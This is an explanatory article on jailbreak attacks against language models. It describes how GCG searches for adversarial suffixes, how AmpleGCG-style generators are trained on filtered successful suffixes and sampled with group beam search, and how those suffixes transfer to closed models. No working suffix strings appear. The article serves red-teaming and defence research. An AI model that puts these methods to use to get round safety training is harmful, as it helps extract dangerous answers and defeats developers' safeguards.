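# Learned generators of adversarial suffixes: training, mass sampling and transfer to closed language models

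## Background: adversarial suffixes, the search that finds them and how success is counted

An adversarial suffix is a string added to the end of a request to make a language model comply when it would otherwise refuse. In 2023 researchers published an automatic search for such strings. The search is slow and returns one string per run, so since 2024 several groups have trained suffix generators, which are models that output hundreds of candidate suffixes in seconds without a new search for each request. The groups build them for red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses before someone else does.

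### Refusals and jailbreaks

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet and some of it objectionable. They then train it further to act as an assistant, and this stage includes safety training. Usually, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Afterwards the language model declines certain requests, typically with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize".

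Safety training works largely through those stock phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measured how far safety training had shifted the output probabilities of Llama and Gemma, the open model families of Meta and Google. Most of the shift fell on the first few tokens of the answer. Even a model with no safety training looked safe when the experimenters forced its answer to begin with a refusal, because text that starts by refusing tends to go on refusing. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a new defence, still describes current models this way. If a model opens with agreement instead, safety training has much less influence on the rest of the answer.

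A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to answer when it should have refused. People wrote the early ones by hand, often as role-play or fiction. Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) note in *SALSA* that these took ingenuity and broke easily. An adversarial suffix is text added after an otherwise unchanged request. The suffixes that automatic search finds mostly look like gibberish, with bits of words, code and punctuation run together. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) think in *AmpleGCG-Plus* that this is part of why they work, since safety training concentrates on natural language.

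### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

This line of work started with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The search minimizes a number that measures how unlikely the model is to begin its answer with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. They targeted only the opening because most requests have many possible answers, and one specific harmful answer would be useless as a target for any other request. They included the restatement because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" a likely first word.

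Write $r$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ for the tokens of the desired opening. The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y \mid r, s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log p(y_t \mid r, s, y_{<t})$$

If the model is certain to begin its answer with the target phrase, the loss is zero. If the probability is one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. The loss measures only this opening, so GCG relies on the assumption that a model that begins by agreeing will continue to comply.

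Minimizing the loss is difficult because tokens are discrete and cannot be adjusted by small amounts. Testing every token of the vocabulary at every position of the suffix would take far too many runs of the model. GCG therefore uses the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each input, to quickly estimate which swaps would help. The estimate is rough because replacing a whole token is not a small change, so GCG draws a random batch of the promising single-token swaps, runs the model on each resulting suffix and computes the true loss. The best suffix in the batch starts the next round. At the end, GCG returns the suffix with the lowest loss and discards all the others, including many that would have worked.

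GCG combines existing techniques. It differs from an older method, AutoPrompt, mainly in considering swaps at every position in each round, while AutoPrompt picks one position and considers swaps only there. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained open model from Meta, this small change raised the success rate from 45% to 56% when Zou and colleagues searched separately for each request.

The same search can also produce a universal suffix, one string meant to work on many requests. It then minimizes the summed loss over several training requests, adding each new request only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. After a search over 25 requests, a single suffix succeeded on 84% of 100 unseen requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's. On Vicuna-7B, an open model with much weaker safety training, the search's success rate was 98%. Surprisingly, the universal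 suffix did better on unseen requests to Llama-2 than the tailored suffixes did on the requests they were made for (84% against 56%). The two sets of requests differed, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a search on one request can settle on a string with a low loss and little real effect.

GCG does not work well on every open model, even with full access to it. In the baseline tests in *AnchorRep* (2026), another defence proposal, GCG succeeded on 77% of requests to a Mistral model but only 5% of requests to Llama-3-8B, which Meta had trained more heavily to refuse.

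### Source models, target models and transfer

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Llama-2. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's weights private and sells access through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard terms "white-box" for access to the weights and "black-box" for access to text only. Some interfaces fall between the two, returning token probabilities as well as text.

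GCG cannot run against a black-box model, but an attacker can run it on an open model and try the resulting suffix on the closed one. The open model is then called the source model and the closed one the target model. A success on the target counts as transfer if the target was not used to find the suffix. When the source and target are the same model, the attack is called direct.

Zou and colleagues ran their search on two sizes of Vicuna, and in one run added two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They then tested the suffixes on closed models with 388 requests. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests when they had no suffix and 34.5% when they had the better of two Vicuna suffixes. For GPT-3.5, the best short suffix raised compliance from 1.8% to 47.4%. Claude 2's compliance rose only from zero to 1.8%. In longer searches, success on the closed models sometimes began to drop while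 the loss on the source models kept falling slowly, a sign that the search had started to fit peculiarities of Vicuna and Guanaco.

### Counting successes

All of these percentages are attack success rates (ASRs), which depend on two choices that the term doesn't specify. The first is the choice of judge, the literature's term for whoever or whatever decides whether an attack worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a response and the request behind it and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge can be a person, a classifier, a language model with written criteria, or a list of refusal phrases. With a phrase list, any response that contains none of the phrases counts as a success, even if it is useless.

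Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much results depend on this. They ran GCG against three open models on the same 50 requests, took one response per request, and scored the responses with three judges. The figures in brackets are for the same requests with no suffix.

| Judge | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of refusal phrases | 34% (0%) | 90% (30%) | 74% (8%) |
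| Fine-tuned classifier | 4% (0%) | 36% (4%) | 24% (0%) |
| Language model with written criteria | 18% (0%) | 34% (24%) | 28% (0%) |

Judged by the phrase list, GCG appears to succeed on almost every request to Vicuna. The language-model judge counts only 17 successes in 50 requests, compared with 12 without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this disagreement alone does not show which judge is right. Settling that requires reliable human labels for the individual responses. But a success rate is hard to interpret unless it is reported with its judge and, preferably, a no-attack baseline.

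The other choice is how many attempts each request gets. ASR counts requests, not responses. If an attacker may try $N$ suffixes on each of $n$ requests, and $J(r_i, a_{ij})$ is the judge's verdict on the response $a_{ij}$ to the $j$-th attempt at request $r_i$, then

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, J(r_i, a_{ij}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } j \le N \,\big]$$

One success in $N$ tries is enough, so ASR@100 can be high even when the per-attempt success rate, the chance that a single suffix works on a given request, is low. In 2023, for example, Zou and colleagues raised success on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 46.9%, and on GPT-3.5 to 86.6%, by trying four suffixes per request (three short ones and a long one that joined the three). The paper's running text gives somewhat higher figures, 53.6% and 87.9%, for what appears to be the same test. The paper's 66% for Google's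 PaLM-2 came from even more attempts, because each suffix got eight responses and one bad response was enough to count as a success.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken mixing such numbers to a medical trial that compares one group's two-year survival with another's three-year survival. The same problem arises with GCG itself. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) report that it succeeded on Llama-2-7B-Chat for 20% of requests, not 56%, when they ran a separate search for each of 30 requests. Both figures could be right, since Liao and Sun required two automatic judges to agree and used a different sample of requests.

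Most work on suffix generators draws its requests from two collections. One is AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built for the GCG paper. It contains 500 harmful strings that the model must reproduce exactly, and a set of harmful instructions for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. Work on suffixes mostly uses the instructions, which cover themes such as cybercrime, misinformation and dangerous or illegal advice. The GCG paper reports 500 instructions, while Liao and Sun count 520. Some are near-duplicates, so Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50. Near-duplicates make a generator harder to evaluate, because a test request may closely resemble one from training.

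MaliciousInstruct gives some protection against that. It has 100 requests in ten categories, including psychological manipulation, defamation and tax offences, and several of these are absent or rare in AdvBench. Its requests are also phrased as questions, while AdvBench's are commands. Researchers who train a generator on AdvBench use MaliciousInstruct to test whether it works on unfamiliar subjects and phrasing.

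### Why researchers turned to generators

One drawback of GCG for red teaming is that it is slow. Liao and Sun needed 122 hours to search separately for 100 requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, or about 73 minutes per request. Rajput and Subramanyam report about 367 seconds per request on the larger Llama-2-13b-chat, a twelfth of that time. Liao and Sun ran a longer search than GCG's default, which explains part of the difference, and hardware and software probably explain some of the rest, so timings are only worth comparing within one paper. At either speed, finding hundreds of different suffixes for each of hundreds of requests would take a very long time.

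The other drawback is that the search yields only one string. A provider that learns of the string can block it, and a universal suffix is especially easy to block because everyone who uses it sends the same text. Zou and colleagues showed their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected their published examples to stop working. But blocking one string does little to fix the underlying weakness, and a developer who has seen only one suffix knows very little about how many others would work.

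Generators avoid the first drawback through amortization. The developer does the computation for many searches once, during training, and each later suffix takes little compute. Paulus and colleagues describe this as a mapping from requests to suffixes. Each request $r$ has a best suffix $s^*(r)$, which GCG approximates from scratch each time. A generator is a model $s_\theta(r)$ whose parameters $\theta$ are adjusted in training until its output approximates $s^*(r)$ well, even for requests it has never seen. Their generator takes one to two seconds per suffix, while they report 20 minutes to several hours for earlier methods. Liao and Sun's generator produced 200 suffixes for each of 100 requests in six minutes. Generators also address the second drawback because they can produce many different suffixes for the same request.

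The generator produces each suffix with little computing, but gathering its training data takes a lot. Liao and Sun ran searches on 445 requests, which at 73 minutes each is roughly 540 hours of computing before any training of the generator. Someone who wanted a single suffix for each of a few dozen requests would do better to run GCG. The generator becomes worthwhile with large numbers of requests, or with many suffixes per request.

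Amortization reduces the work of finding suffixes but not of testing them. Testing 200 suffixes on one request still takes 200 calls to the target model and up to 200 verdicts from the judge. For closed models, where each call costs money, Liao and Sun cut their test set from 100 requests to 50, as did Kumar and colleagues.

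## Collecting the training data: successful suffixes that the search discards

Training a generator requires many pairs of a request and a suffix that works on it. A GCG search returns only one suffix, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat that suffix often fails. Liao and Sun found their training pairs among the candidates that the search discards.

### Why a low loss does not guarantee success

GCG returns the suffix with the lowest loss, on the assumption that it is the most likely to work. To check this, Liao and Sun picked one AdvBench request at random, ran the search against Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested the candidates from every step. Some suffixes with a low loss failed, while many with a higher loss worked. Suffixes with a lower loss still succeeded more often.

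One request is weak evidence, but *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found the same mismatch among about a thousand suffixes sampled at regular intervals during a search. The most successful suffix was not the one with the lowest loss. This was also true within the last 50 suffixes, whether success was measured with a list of refusal phrases or a classifier.

Both papers trace the mismatch to the first token of the answer. GCG averages its loss over the whole target opening, so low losses on most tokens can offset a very high loss on one. Suppose the opening has 20 tokens. With suffix A, the first token, "Sure", has a loss of 6, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 400. The other 19 tokens each have a loss of 0.02, so the average is 0.32. With suffix B, every token has a loss of 0.5, so the average is higher, but "Sure" has a probability of 61%. GCG ranks A above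 B because A has the lower average. Yet a model that always writes its most likely token will open with "Sure" under B and almost certainly with something else under A, probably a refusal. After "Sure", the model may depart from the exact target phrase, but many other compliant continuations would do just as well.

The later tokens can score well because GCG measures the probability of each target token as if the model had already written all the target tokens before it. After "Sure, here is", a restatement of the request is easy to predict. But the model has to write "Sure" itself, and if it writes "Sorry" instead, the good scores on later tokens don't matter. Liao and Sun took low-loss suffixes that had failed and, at each position, ranked the target token against the rest of the vocabulary. The target token ranked much lower at the first position than at later positions, where it was at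 or near the top.

They connect this to exposure bias, which arises when a model learns to predict each token from correct preceding text but must later continue from its own output. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) explained that early mistakes can grow quickly because they lead the model into situations that were absent from its training. The parallel with GCG is loose, because a safety-trained model has been trained on refusals. Even a model with no safety training tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* reports that making the base version of Llama-2-7B begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its harmful answers from 69% of requests to 2%.

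Liao and Sun gave the first several tokens extra weight in the loss, but low-loss suffixes still failed, which suggests that the first token is not the whole problem. Zhou and colleagues use a similar weighting in their attack but combine it with a second term that penalizes refusal phrases.

Another reason for the mismatch is that a compliant opening doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, ran 800 GCG attacks on four open models and labelled the responses by hand, accepting only answers that were complete, on topic and realistic. Attacks that reached a lower loss met fewer refusals, but more than 80% of them still failed because the models opened as intended and then gave an incomplete or off-target answer. Forcing the models to start with the target opening, equivalent to a loss of zero, did little to raise the success rate. Beyer, Scholten and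 colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, similarly found that refusals by Llama 3.1 8B became rarer as the GCG search went on, but the other answers became no more likely to be highly harmful.

The mismatch also occurs in attacks on LLaDA, a model that fills in the gaps in its answer over several passes instead of writing from left to right (*GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM*, 2026). When the adversarial string came before the request, the search found a working prompt 11 percentage points more often than it returned one.

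### Keeping every candidate

Because the loss doesn't reliably predict whether a suffix will work, Liao and Sun kept and tested every candidate from the search. They did this for 30 AdvBench requests and counted a request as broken if any suffix worked. They also tested universal suffixes from a search over 25 other requests. To save time and memory, they kept only the lowest-loss suffix from each step of that search. The figures in brackets are the average number of different successful suffixes per broken request.

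| Search | Suffixes tested | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate search for each request | The one with the lowest loss | 20% (1) | 93% (1) |
| Separate search for each request | All candidates | 77% (12,321) | 100% (46,205) |
| One universal search | The one with the lowest loss | 23% (1) | 93% (1) |
| One universal search | The best from each step | 83% (129) | 100% (83) |

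The jump from 20% to 77% compares one attempt with a great many. Liao and Sun put the number of candidates at 192,000 per request in a later test, and the search settings they report would give 256,000. On 17 of the 30 requests, the lowest-loss suffix failed even though another candidate worked, so choosing by loss often misses a working suffix. But the result doesn't separate the effect of better suffixes from the effect of more tries. Extra tries can help a lot even without new suffixes. When Beyer and colleagues drew 50 responses instead of one from Llama 3.1 8B at the end of a GCG search, the success rate rose from 37% to 79%.

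A fairer test of the loss would compare the lowest-loss suffix with a randomly chosen candidate. Liao and Sun don't make this comparison, but their figures allow a rough estimate. About 12,300 of 192,000 candidates (6%) worked on the 23 requests that they broke, and none worked on the other seven. A random candidate would therefore succeed on about 5% of requests, compared with 20% for the lowest-loss suffix.

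In the later test, on 100 requests, this advantage disappeared. Keeping every candidate broke 16 requests, while the lowest-loss suffix broke one, about what a random pick would achieve. These numbers are small, and more than half of the 100 requests had already resisted the search. However, of the five attack methods that Beyer and colleagues studied, GCG's prompts improved most consistently during the search. The loss therefore seems useful for steering the search towards successful suffixes, but poor for picking the best one at the end.

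### From candidates to training pairs

Liao and Sun used this finding to produce training data, with a procedure they call overgenerate-then-filter. They ran a separate search for each of 445 AdvBench requests, kept all the candidate suffixes, and tested each one on the model under attack. A suffix stayed in the collection only if the model's response contained no phrase from a list of refusals and Beaver-Cost, a model that scores how harmful a response is, rated it harmful.

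Liao and Sun collected successful suffixes for both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. They wanted to train a generator for each model on the same requests, so they kept only the 318 requests that had at least one successful suffix on each model. A suffix did not have to work on both models. For a separate generator aimed at both models, they did require this, which left only 186 requests and 17,950 pairs of requests and suffixes.

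The successful suffixes for a given request are much less varied than their number suggests. At each step, GCG makes all its candidates by changing one token of the same suffix. If one candidate works, many of the others probably do too, which would help explain how a single search can yield 12,000 successes. Liao and Sun found that turning one candidate from these searches into another took 28 edits on average, compared with 51 for the universal suffixes, of which they had saved only one per step.

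A generator trained on a random selection might therefore see many versions of nearly the same string. Suffixes from distant steps differ more because the changes accumulate, and they also tend to differ in loss, which falls as the search goes on. To get more varied examples, Liao and Sun divided the successful suffixes for each request into 100 bands by loss and took suffixes from each band in turn, up to 200 per request. Generators trained on suffixes chosen at random, or by taking turns across search steps, had similar success rates on a set of validation requests, so the reason to prefer loss bands is the expected variety rather than a measured gain in success.

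The cap of 200 also stops the most easily broken requests from dominating the data. Without it, a request with tens of thousands of successful suffixes would count for far more in training than one with a hundred. For Vicuna, every request reached the cap, giving 63,600 pairs. For Llama-2, some requests had fewer than 200 successful suffixes, so the total was 58,111. Kumar and colleagues later removed the cap and used all the successful suffixes for Llama-2, which came to 6.6 million pairs, more than 100 times as many.

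### Suffixes that work on several models

For attacks on closed models, Liao and Sun used a stricter filter. They ran the search on four source models at once, the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, and kept only the suffixes that succeeded on all four. This left 23,420 pairs from 140 requests.

A suffix that works on one model may depend on a quirk of that model. Searching on several models at once reduces this risk but does not remove it, since a suffix can have a low combined loss and still fail on one of them. The filter checks each model's response separately. A suffix that passes all four checks is more likely to exploit something the models have in common, which a fifth model may share.

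How much this helps depends on how different the source models are. Vicuna and Guanaco are both fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA models, so using two sizes of each does not provide four independent tests. A suffix that exploits a weakness peculiar to the LLaMA family could pass the filter every time. Even related models can differ sharply, however, as Liao and Sun found with Llama-2 and Vicuna. Their generator for Vicuna succeeded on none of 100 test requests to Llama-2 with 100 suffixes per request, while their generator for Llama-2 succeeded on 57% of the requests to Vicuna.

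Liao and Sun did not train a generator on suffixes from the same four-model search without the filter, so the filter's separate contribution is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model they used only for testing. With 100 suffixes per request, the generator for Llama-2 succeeded on 87% of requests and the generator for Vicuna on 92%. The generator trained on suffixes that worked on both reached 94%, despite having less than a third as many training pairs. That is a small gain on an easy target, and the joint search may explain it just as well as the filter does.

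Kumar and colleagues kept the requirement that a suffix work on all four models, ran more searches, and again used every successful suffix. Their collection for attacking GPT models has about five million pairs from 366 requests.

### What filtering does to the data

Filtering removes requests as well as suffixes. Liao and Sun started with 445 requests and lost 127 before training, so their generator learned only from requests on which the search had succeeded. This could skew the mix of subjects in the training data. Zhu and colleagues observe that newer models are often lenient about misinformation but strict about self-harm and child abuse. A search on such a model would leave few training examples for the stricter subjects.

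The filter removes requests that resisted one run of one kind of search, but other suffixes may still work on them. Liao and Sun put 56 of the 127 into their test set. Separate searches, with about 192,000 candidates per request, had broken none of the 56. The universal suffix with the lowest loss worked on 15 of them, and at least one of the 257 universal suffixes they had saved worked on 45. A separate search follows one path, and if that path fails, most of its candidates are small variations on a failed suffix.

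The judges also affect what goes into the data. Kumar and colleagues found that Beaver-Cost often approved responses that were not refusals but contained nothing harmful. In one case Llama-2 treated the code-like suffix as a search pattern and explained what it would match, and in another it listed words it was not allowed to use. Filtering again with a classifier built to judge jailbreaks removed about 24% of the pairs, reducing them from 6.6 million to 5.05 million, and slightly improved the generator.

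False successes probably do the most damage on the requests that are hardest to break. If the judges wrongly approve one response in a thousand, 192,000 candidates will include 192 false successes. These hardly matter for a request with 12,000 real successes, but for a request with none they would supply nearly all of the 200 training examples. This extreme case does not seem to have occurred in Liao and Sun's data, since all 318 requests still had successful suffixes after the stricter check. But requests with only a few real successes may have contributed mostly bad examples.

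Judges can also reject real successes. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a phrase list that counts a harmful answer as a refusal because the request contains a listed word. The list that Liao and Sun used includes "illegal" and "legally", which a model may well repeat when it agrees to help with something illegal. GCG makes this repetition more likely because its target opening restates the request. Some requests may therefore have dropped out because of their wording, even though the model had complied.

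## Training the generator and drawing varied suffixes from it

Liao and Sun made their generator, AmpleGCG, by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the pairs of requests and successful suffixes they had collected. Llama-2-7B is the pretrained model that underlies Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### Predicting a suffix from a request

The generator reads a request $r$ and writes a suffix $s$ one token at a time, so the probability it gives to a whole suffix of length $T$ is a product:

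$$p_\theta(s \mid r) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(s_t \mid r, s_{<t})$$

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximize $\sum \log p_\theta(s \mid r)$ over the training pairs. This is conditional language modelling, the same method used to train a translation model on pairs of sentences. At each position the model receives the request and the correct suffix so far, and training raises the probability of the next correct token.

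Most requests in the training data come with many different suffixes, so the model does best by spreading its probability over them rather than learning one suffix per request. If half the suffixes for a request start with a bracket, the model should ideally give a bracket a 50% probability of being the first token. A trained generator therefore represents a distribution of suffixes, from which a user can draw as many as needed.

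The filter uses the target model to decide which suffixes enter the training data, but the training itself does not involve the target model, so the generator never gets feedback on whether its own suffixes work. It learns to imitate successful suffixes, in the hope that similar strings will also succeed. That is far from certain, because at a given step of a GCG search, some candidates work while others that differ by only a token or two fail.

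### Why beam search produces near-copies

The simplest way to use the generator is greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every position and so produces one suffix per request. That suffix usually fails. In *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested AmpleGCG this way against Llama-2-7B-Chat on all 520 AdvBench requests, including those used to train it. The suffixes worked on 17% to 25% of the requests, depending on the judge.

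Choosing each token at random according to its probability gives more suffixes, but the likely ones repeat often. When Liao and Sun drew 1,000 suffixes with a common version of this method, only 208 were different.

Beam search avoids exact repeats. It keeps a fixed number of partial suffixes, extends each by every possible token, and keeps the most likely results. However, the suffixes it returns tend to be slight variations on one string. If one opening is ten times as likely as any other, and replacing a late token with the second choice might only halve the string's probability, many variations on the favoured opening will outrank the best string with a different opening. *Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in image captioning, where beam search returned lists of captions that differed only in their last few words.

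Their solution, which Liao and Sun call group beam search, divides the beams into groups that take turns at each position. A group pays a penalty for choosing a token that earlier groups have already chosen at that position. In the simplest version, group $g$ scores each token $v$ as

$$\log p_\theta(v \mid r, s^{g}_{<t}) - \lambda\, n_g(v)$$

where $s^{g}_{<t}$ is the group's own suffix so far, $n_g(v)$ is the number of earlier groups that chose $v$ at this position, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

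Suppose the first token has three options with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the penalty divides a token's probability by ten for each earlier use. The first group takes the 60% token. That token's score drops to 6% for the second group, which takes the 30% token. For the third group, the scores are 6%, 3% and 10%, so it takes the third token. For the fourth, they are 6%, 3% and 1%, so it takes the first token again. The first three groups now have different beginnings, so the model's predictions for them differ too.

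Vijayakumar and colleagues found that giving each group a single beam explores the most, and Liao and Sun also use one beam per group. The drawback is that later groups have to use tokens with lower probability under the model. Liao and Sun compared the three methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 test requests. The figures in brackets are the average number of different successful suffixes per broken request.

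| Suffixes per request | Group beam search | Ordinary beam search | Random sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 83% (4) | 80% (9) | 82% (6) |
| 100 | 93% (7) | 89% (17) | 85% (10) |
| 200 | 99% (11) | 94% (32) | 91% (15) |
| 1,000 | 100% (38) | 99% (142) | 94% (42) |

Ordinary beam search finds two to four times as many successful suffixes as group beam search, but it succeeds on slightly fewer requests. Liao and Sun attribute this to requests for which the working suffixes are not among the generator's most likely outputs, so near-copies of the likely ones all fail together. Group beam search finds working suffixes for some of these requests, but far fewer for easy ones.

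The differences in success rate are small, at most eight requests out of 100. The group beam search figures are identical to the paper's main results, so Liao and Sun seem to have compared the methods on the test requests. This would slightly inflate the reported success rate of the method they chose.

### How much better than plain GCG?

The generator reached a 99% success rate with 200 suffixes, while the usual form of GCG broke one of the 100 requests. Most of that gap comes from the choice of requests and the number of attempts.

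| Method | Suffixes tried per request | Requests broken (of 100) | Time to produce the suffixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate GCG search, lowest loss | 1 | 1 | 122 hours |
| Separate GCG search, all candidates | 192,000 | 16 | 122 hours |
| Universal GCG search, lowest loss | 1 | 39 | 6 hours |
| Universal GCG search, best from each step | 257 | 94 | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 257 | 99 | 7 minutes |

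Separate searches had failed on 56 of these requests before the test. Even among the other 44, they broke only 16 (36%), compared with 71% of the requests in the data collection. Liao and Sun do not explain the drop.

The AmpleGCG paper presents the 56 requests as a challenging test, and AmpleGCG broke 54 of them (96%) with 100 suffixes and all of them with 1,000. With 100 suffixes it broke 93 of all 100 requests, which means it broke 39 of the other 44 (89%). Its success rate was slightly higher on the challenging requests, so they were apparently hard for separate searches but not for attacks in general.

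The universal suffixes from plain GCG support the same conclusion. Liao and Sun report that the 257 suffixes broke 45 of the 56 requests, but this does not fit with the total of 94 in the table. Even if the suffixes also broke all of the other 44 requests, the total would be only 89, so a total of 94 requires at least 50 of the 56. With either figure, plain GCG had already broken at least four-fifths of the requests that were supposed to be hard.

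With equal numbers of suffixes, AmpleGCG breaks 99 requests and the universal suffixes break 94, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, 100 of AmpleGCG's suffixes do about as well as 257 universal ones. The average universal suffix is stronger, since each broken request fell to about 30 of the 257 universal suffixes but only 12 of AmpleGCG's. But AmpleGCG's suffixes are more varied, so at least one of them works on more requests.

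Vicuna-7B is too easy a target for comparing the methods. A single suffix from a separate search succeeded on 96% of the requests, and 50 suffixes from a generator trained for Vicuna succeeded on 99%.

Liao and Sun trained another generator on suffixes effective against both Llama-2 and Vicuna. The average they report across three target models implies that this generator broke 99% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 suffixes, compared with 93% for the generator trained for Llama-2 alone, which had a much larger training set. Suffixes that work on two models may be better examples to learn from.

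Later work by another group supports the high success rates on open models. Rajput and Subramanyam trained AmpleGCG-Plus, the improved version by Kumar and colleagues, on suffixes for Llama-2-13b-chat. With 100 suffixes per request and a different judge, the attack succeeded on 99% of AdvBench requests to that model and 100% of requests to Vicuna-7B and a Mistral model.

None of these comparisons shows how much better the generator does than simply reusing suffixes from its training data. Liao and Sun did not run the obvious control, which is to try 200 randomly chosen training suffixes on each new request. They found that none of AmpleGCG's suffixes matched the 192,000 candidates per request from separate searches on the test requests, but the generator could still have copied suffixes from its training set.

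Generators do copy some training suffixes. When Kumar and colleagues tested AmpleGCG-Plus against a defended version of Llama-2, 22 of the 65 successful suffixes were already in the training data. That test used all of AdvBench, including the training requests, so it probably overstates copying on new requests. Rajput and Subramanyam compared their own, quite different generator with random picks from its training suffixes, using GPT-4o as the target. The generator's suffixes succeeded on 45% of requests and the random picks on 32%, a difference at the edge of what chance could produce with 100 requests.

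### When the training cost pays off

A separate search took 1.22 hours on average, so AmpleGCG's 445 training searches come to about 543 hours. Each new request then takes about four seconds. Leaving aside the fine-tuning, for which Liao and Sun give no time, the hours needed for $n$ new requests are

$$\text{separate searches: } 1.22\,n \qquad\qquad \text{generator: } 1.22 \times 445 + 0.0011\,n$$

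The two options take equal time at about 445 requests, when the generator has replaced as many searches as its training required. A faster search doesn't change this number much because it shortens both options. At the 367 seconds per request that Rajput and Subramanyam measured, collecting the data would take about 45 hours, and the two would still be equal at around 450 requests.

| New requests | Separate searches | Generator, including its training data | One universal search |
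| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 122 hours | 543 hours | 6 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,220 hours | 544 hours | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | 12,200 hours | 554 hours | 6 hours |

The universal search in the last column is the strongest alternative to the generator, because its computing time does not grow with the number of requests. The generator always takes more computing time in total. Producing its training data took as much as 90 universal searches, which would yield about 23,000 suffixes at 257 each. Liao and Sun do not test whether suffixes pooled from even a few universal searches would match their generator.

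The figure of 543 hours is also an underestimate of the time needed to produce the training data. Liao and Sun list the same 122 hours whether they test one suffix per request or all 192,000, so that figure must leave out the testing. For 445 requests, testing every candidate requires obtaining and judging about 85 million responses from the target model.

Universal search is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to know whether a model is vulnerable to suffixes. A generator is more useful to a developer who is collecting varied examples to train a defence, or checking whether a filter blocks more than a list of known strings. Liao and Sun chose not to train on universal suffixes because developers can easily block them.

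### Pretraining, more data and a stricter filter

Kumar and colleagues kept AmpleGCG's basic design but varied whether the generator started from a pretrained model, how many successful suffixes it learned from, and how strictly they filtered those suffixes. They measured success on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 suffixes per request.

| Starting point | Up to 200 suffixes per request | All successful suffixes | All that passed a stricter filter |
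| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | 78% | 74% | not tested |
| Pretrained Llama-2-7B | 93% | 96% | 99% |

The reported tests used 50 requests, so every success rate should be an even percentage, but 93% and 99% are not. Whatever the explanation, a gap of three percentage points amounts to one or two requests, so the gains from more data and stricter filtering may be due to chance.

Pretraining made a much larger difference, of 15 points with the smaller dataset and 22 with the larger one. Each generator went through its data the same number of times, so the one that started from random weights got 114 times as much training with the full dataset. It still did no better than with the smaller one, perhaps because the extra pairs cover the same 318 requests and include many near-copies.

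It is not obvious why pretraining on natural language should make a model better at writing gibberish. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that it helps the model group similar requests and match each group with suitable kinds of suffix, but they did not examine the generator's internal workings to test this.

A simpler explanation is that only the suffixes are gibberish. The requests are ordinary English, which a model with random weights has to learn to process from 318 examples. A pretrained model can already recognize that two differently worded requests concern the same crime. Its pretraining text also included the kinds of code, markup and real words that appear in the suffixes. Pretrained weights may also be a better starting point for almost any training. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

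Kumar and colleagues relate their result to a debate in linguistics over whether language models can learn "impossible" languages, which break rules that all human languages seem to share. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on English text with shuffled words or artificial grammar rules, and found that it had more difficulty learning this text than normal English. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment with nine languages and more kinds of alteration. In most cases GPT-2 learned the altered language as easily as the original.

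Both groups trained GPT-2 from scratch on each language, so they tested whether the model's design favours natural languages. They did not test whether learning a natural language first helps the model learn gibberish, so the question about suffixes remains open.

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) comes closer, because it starts with pretrained models. The researchers searched for garbled strings that models understood as equivalent to normal instructions, then fine-tuned three models on the garbled versions. In head-to-head comparisons, these models won 47% to 52% of the time against models fine-tuned on the original instructions. So pretrained models can extract meaning from text that looks like nonsense, apparently by ignoring irrelevant tokens. This is indirect support at best, because a suffix generator has to write such text rather than read it.

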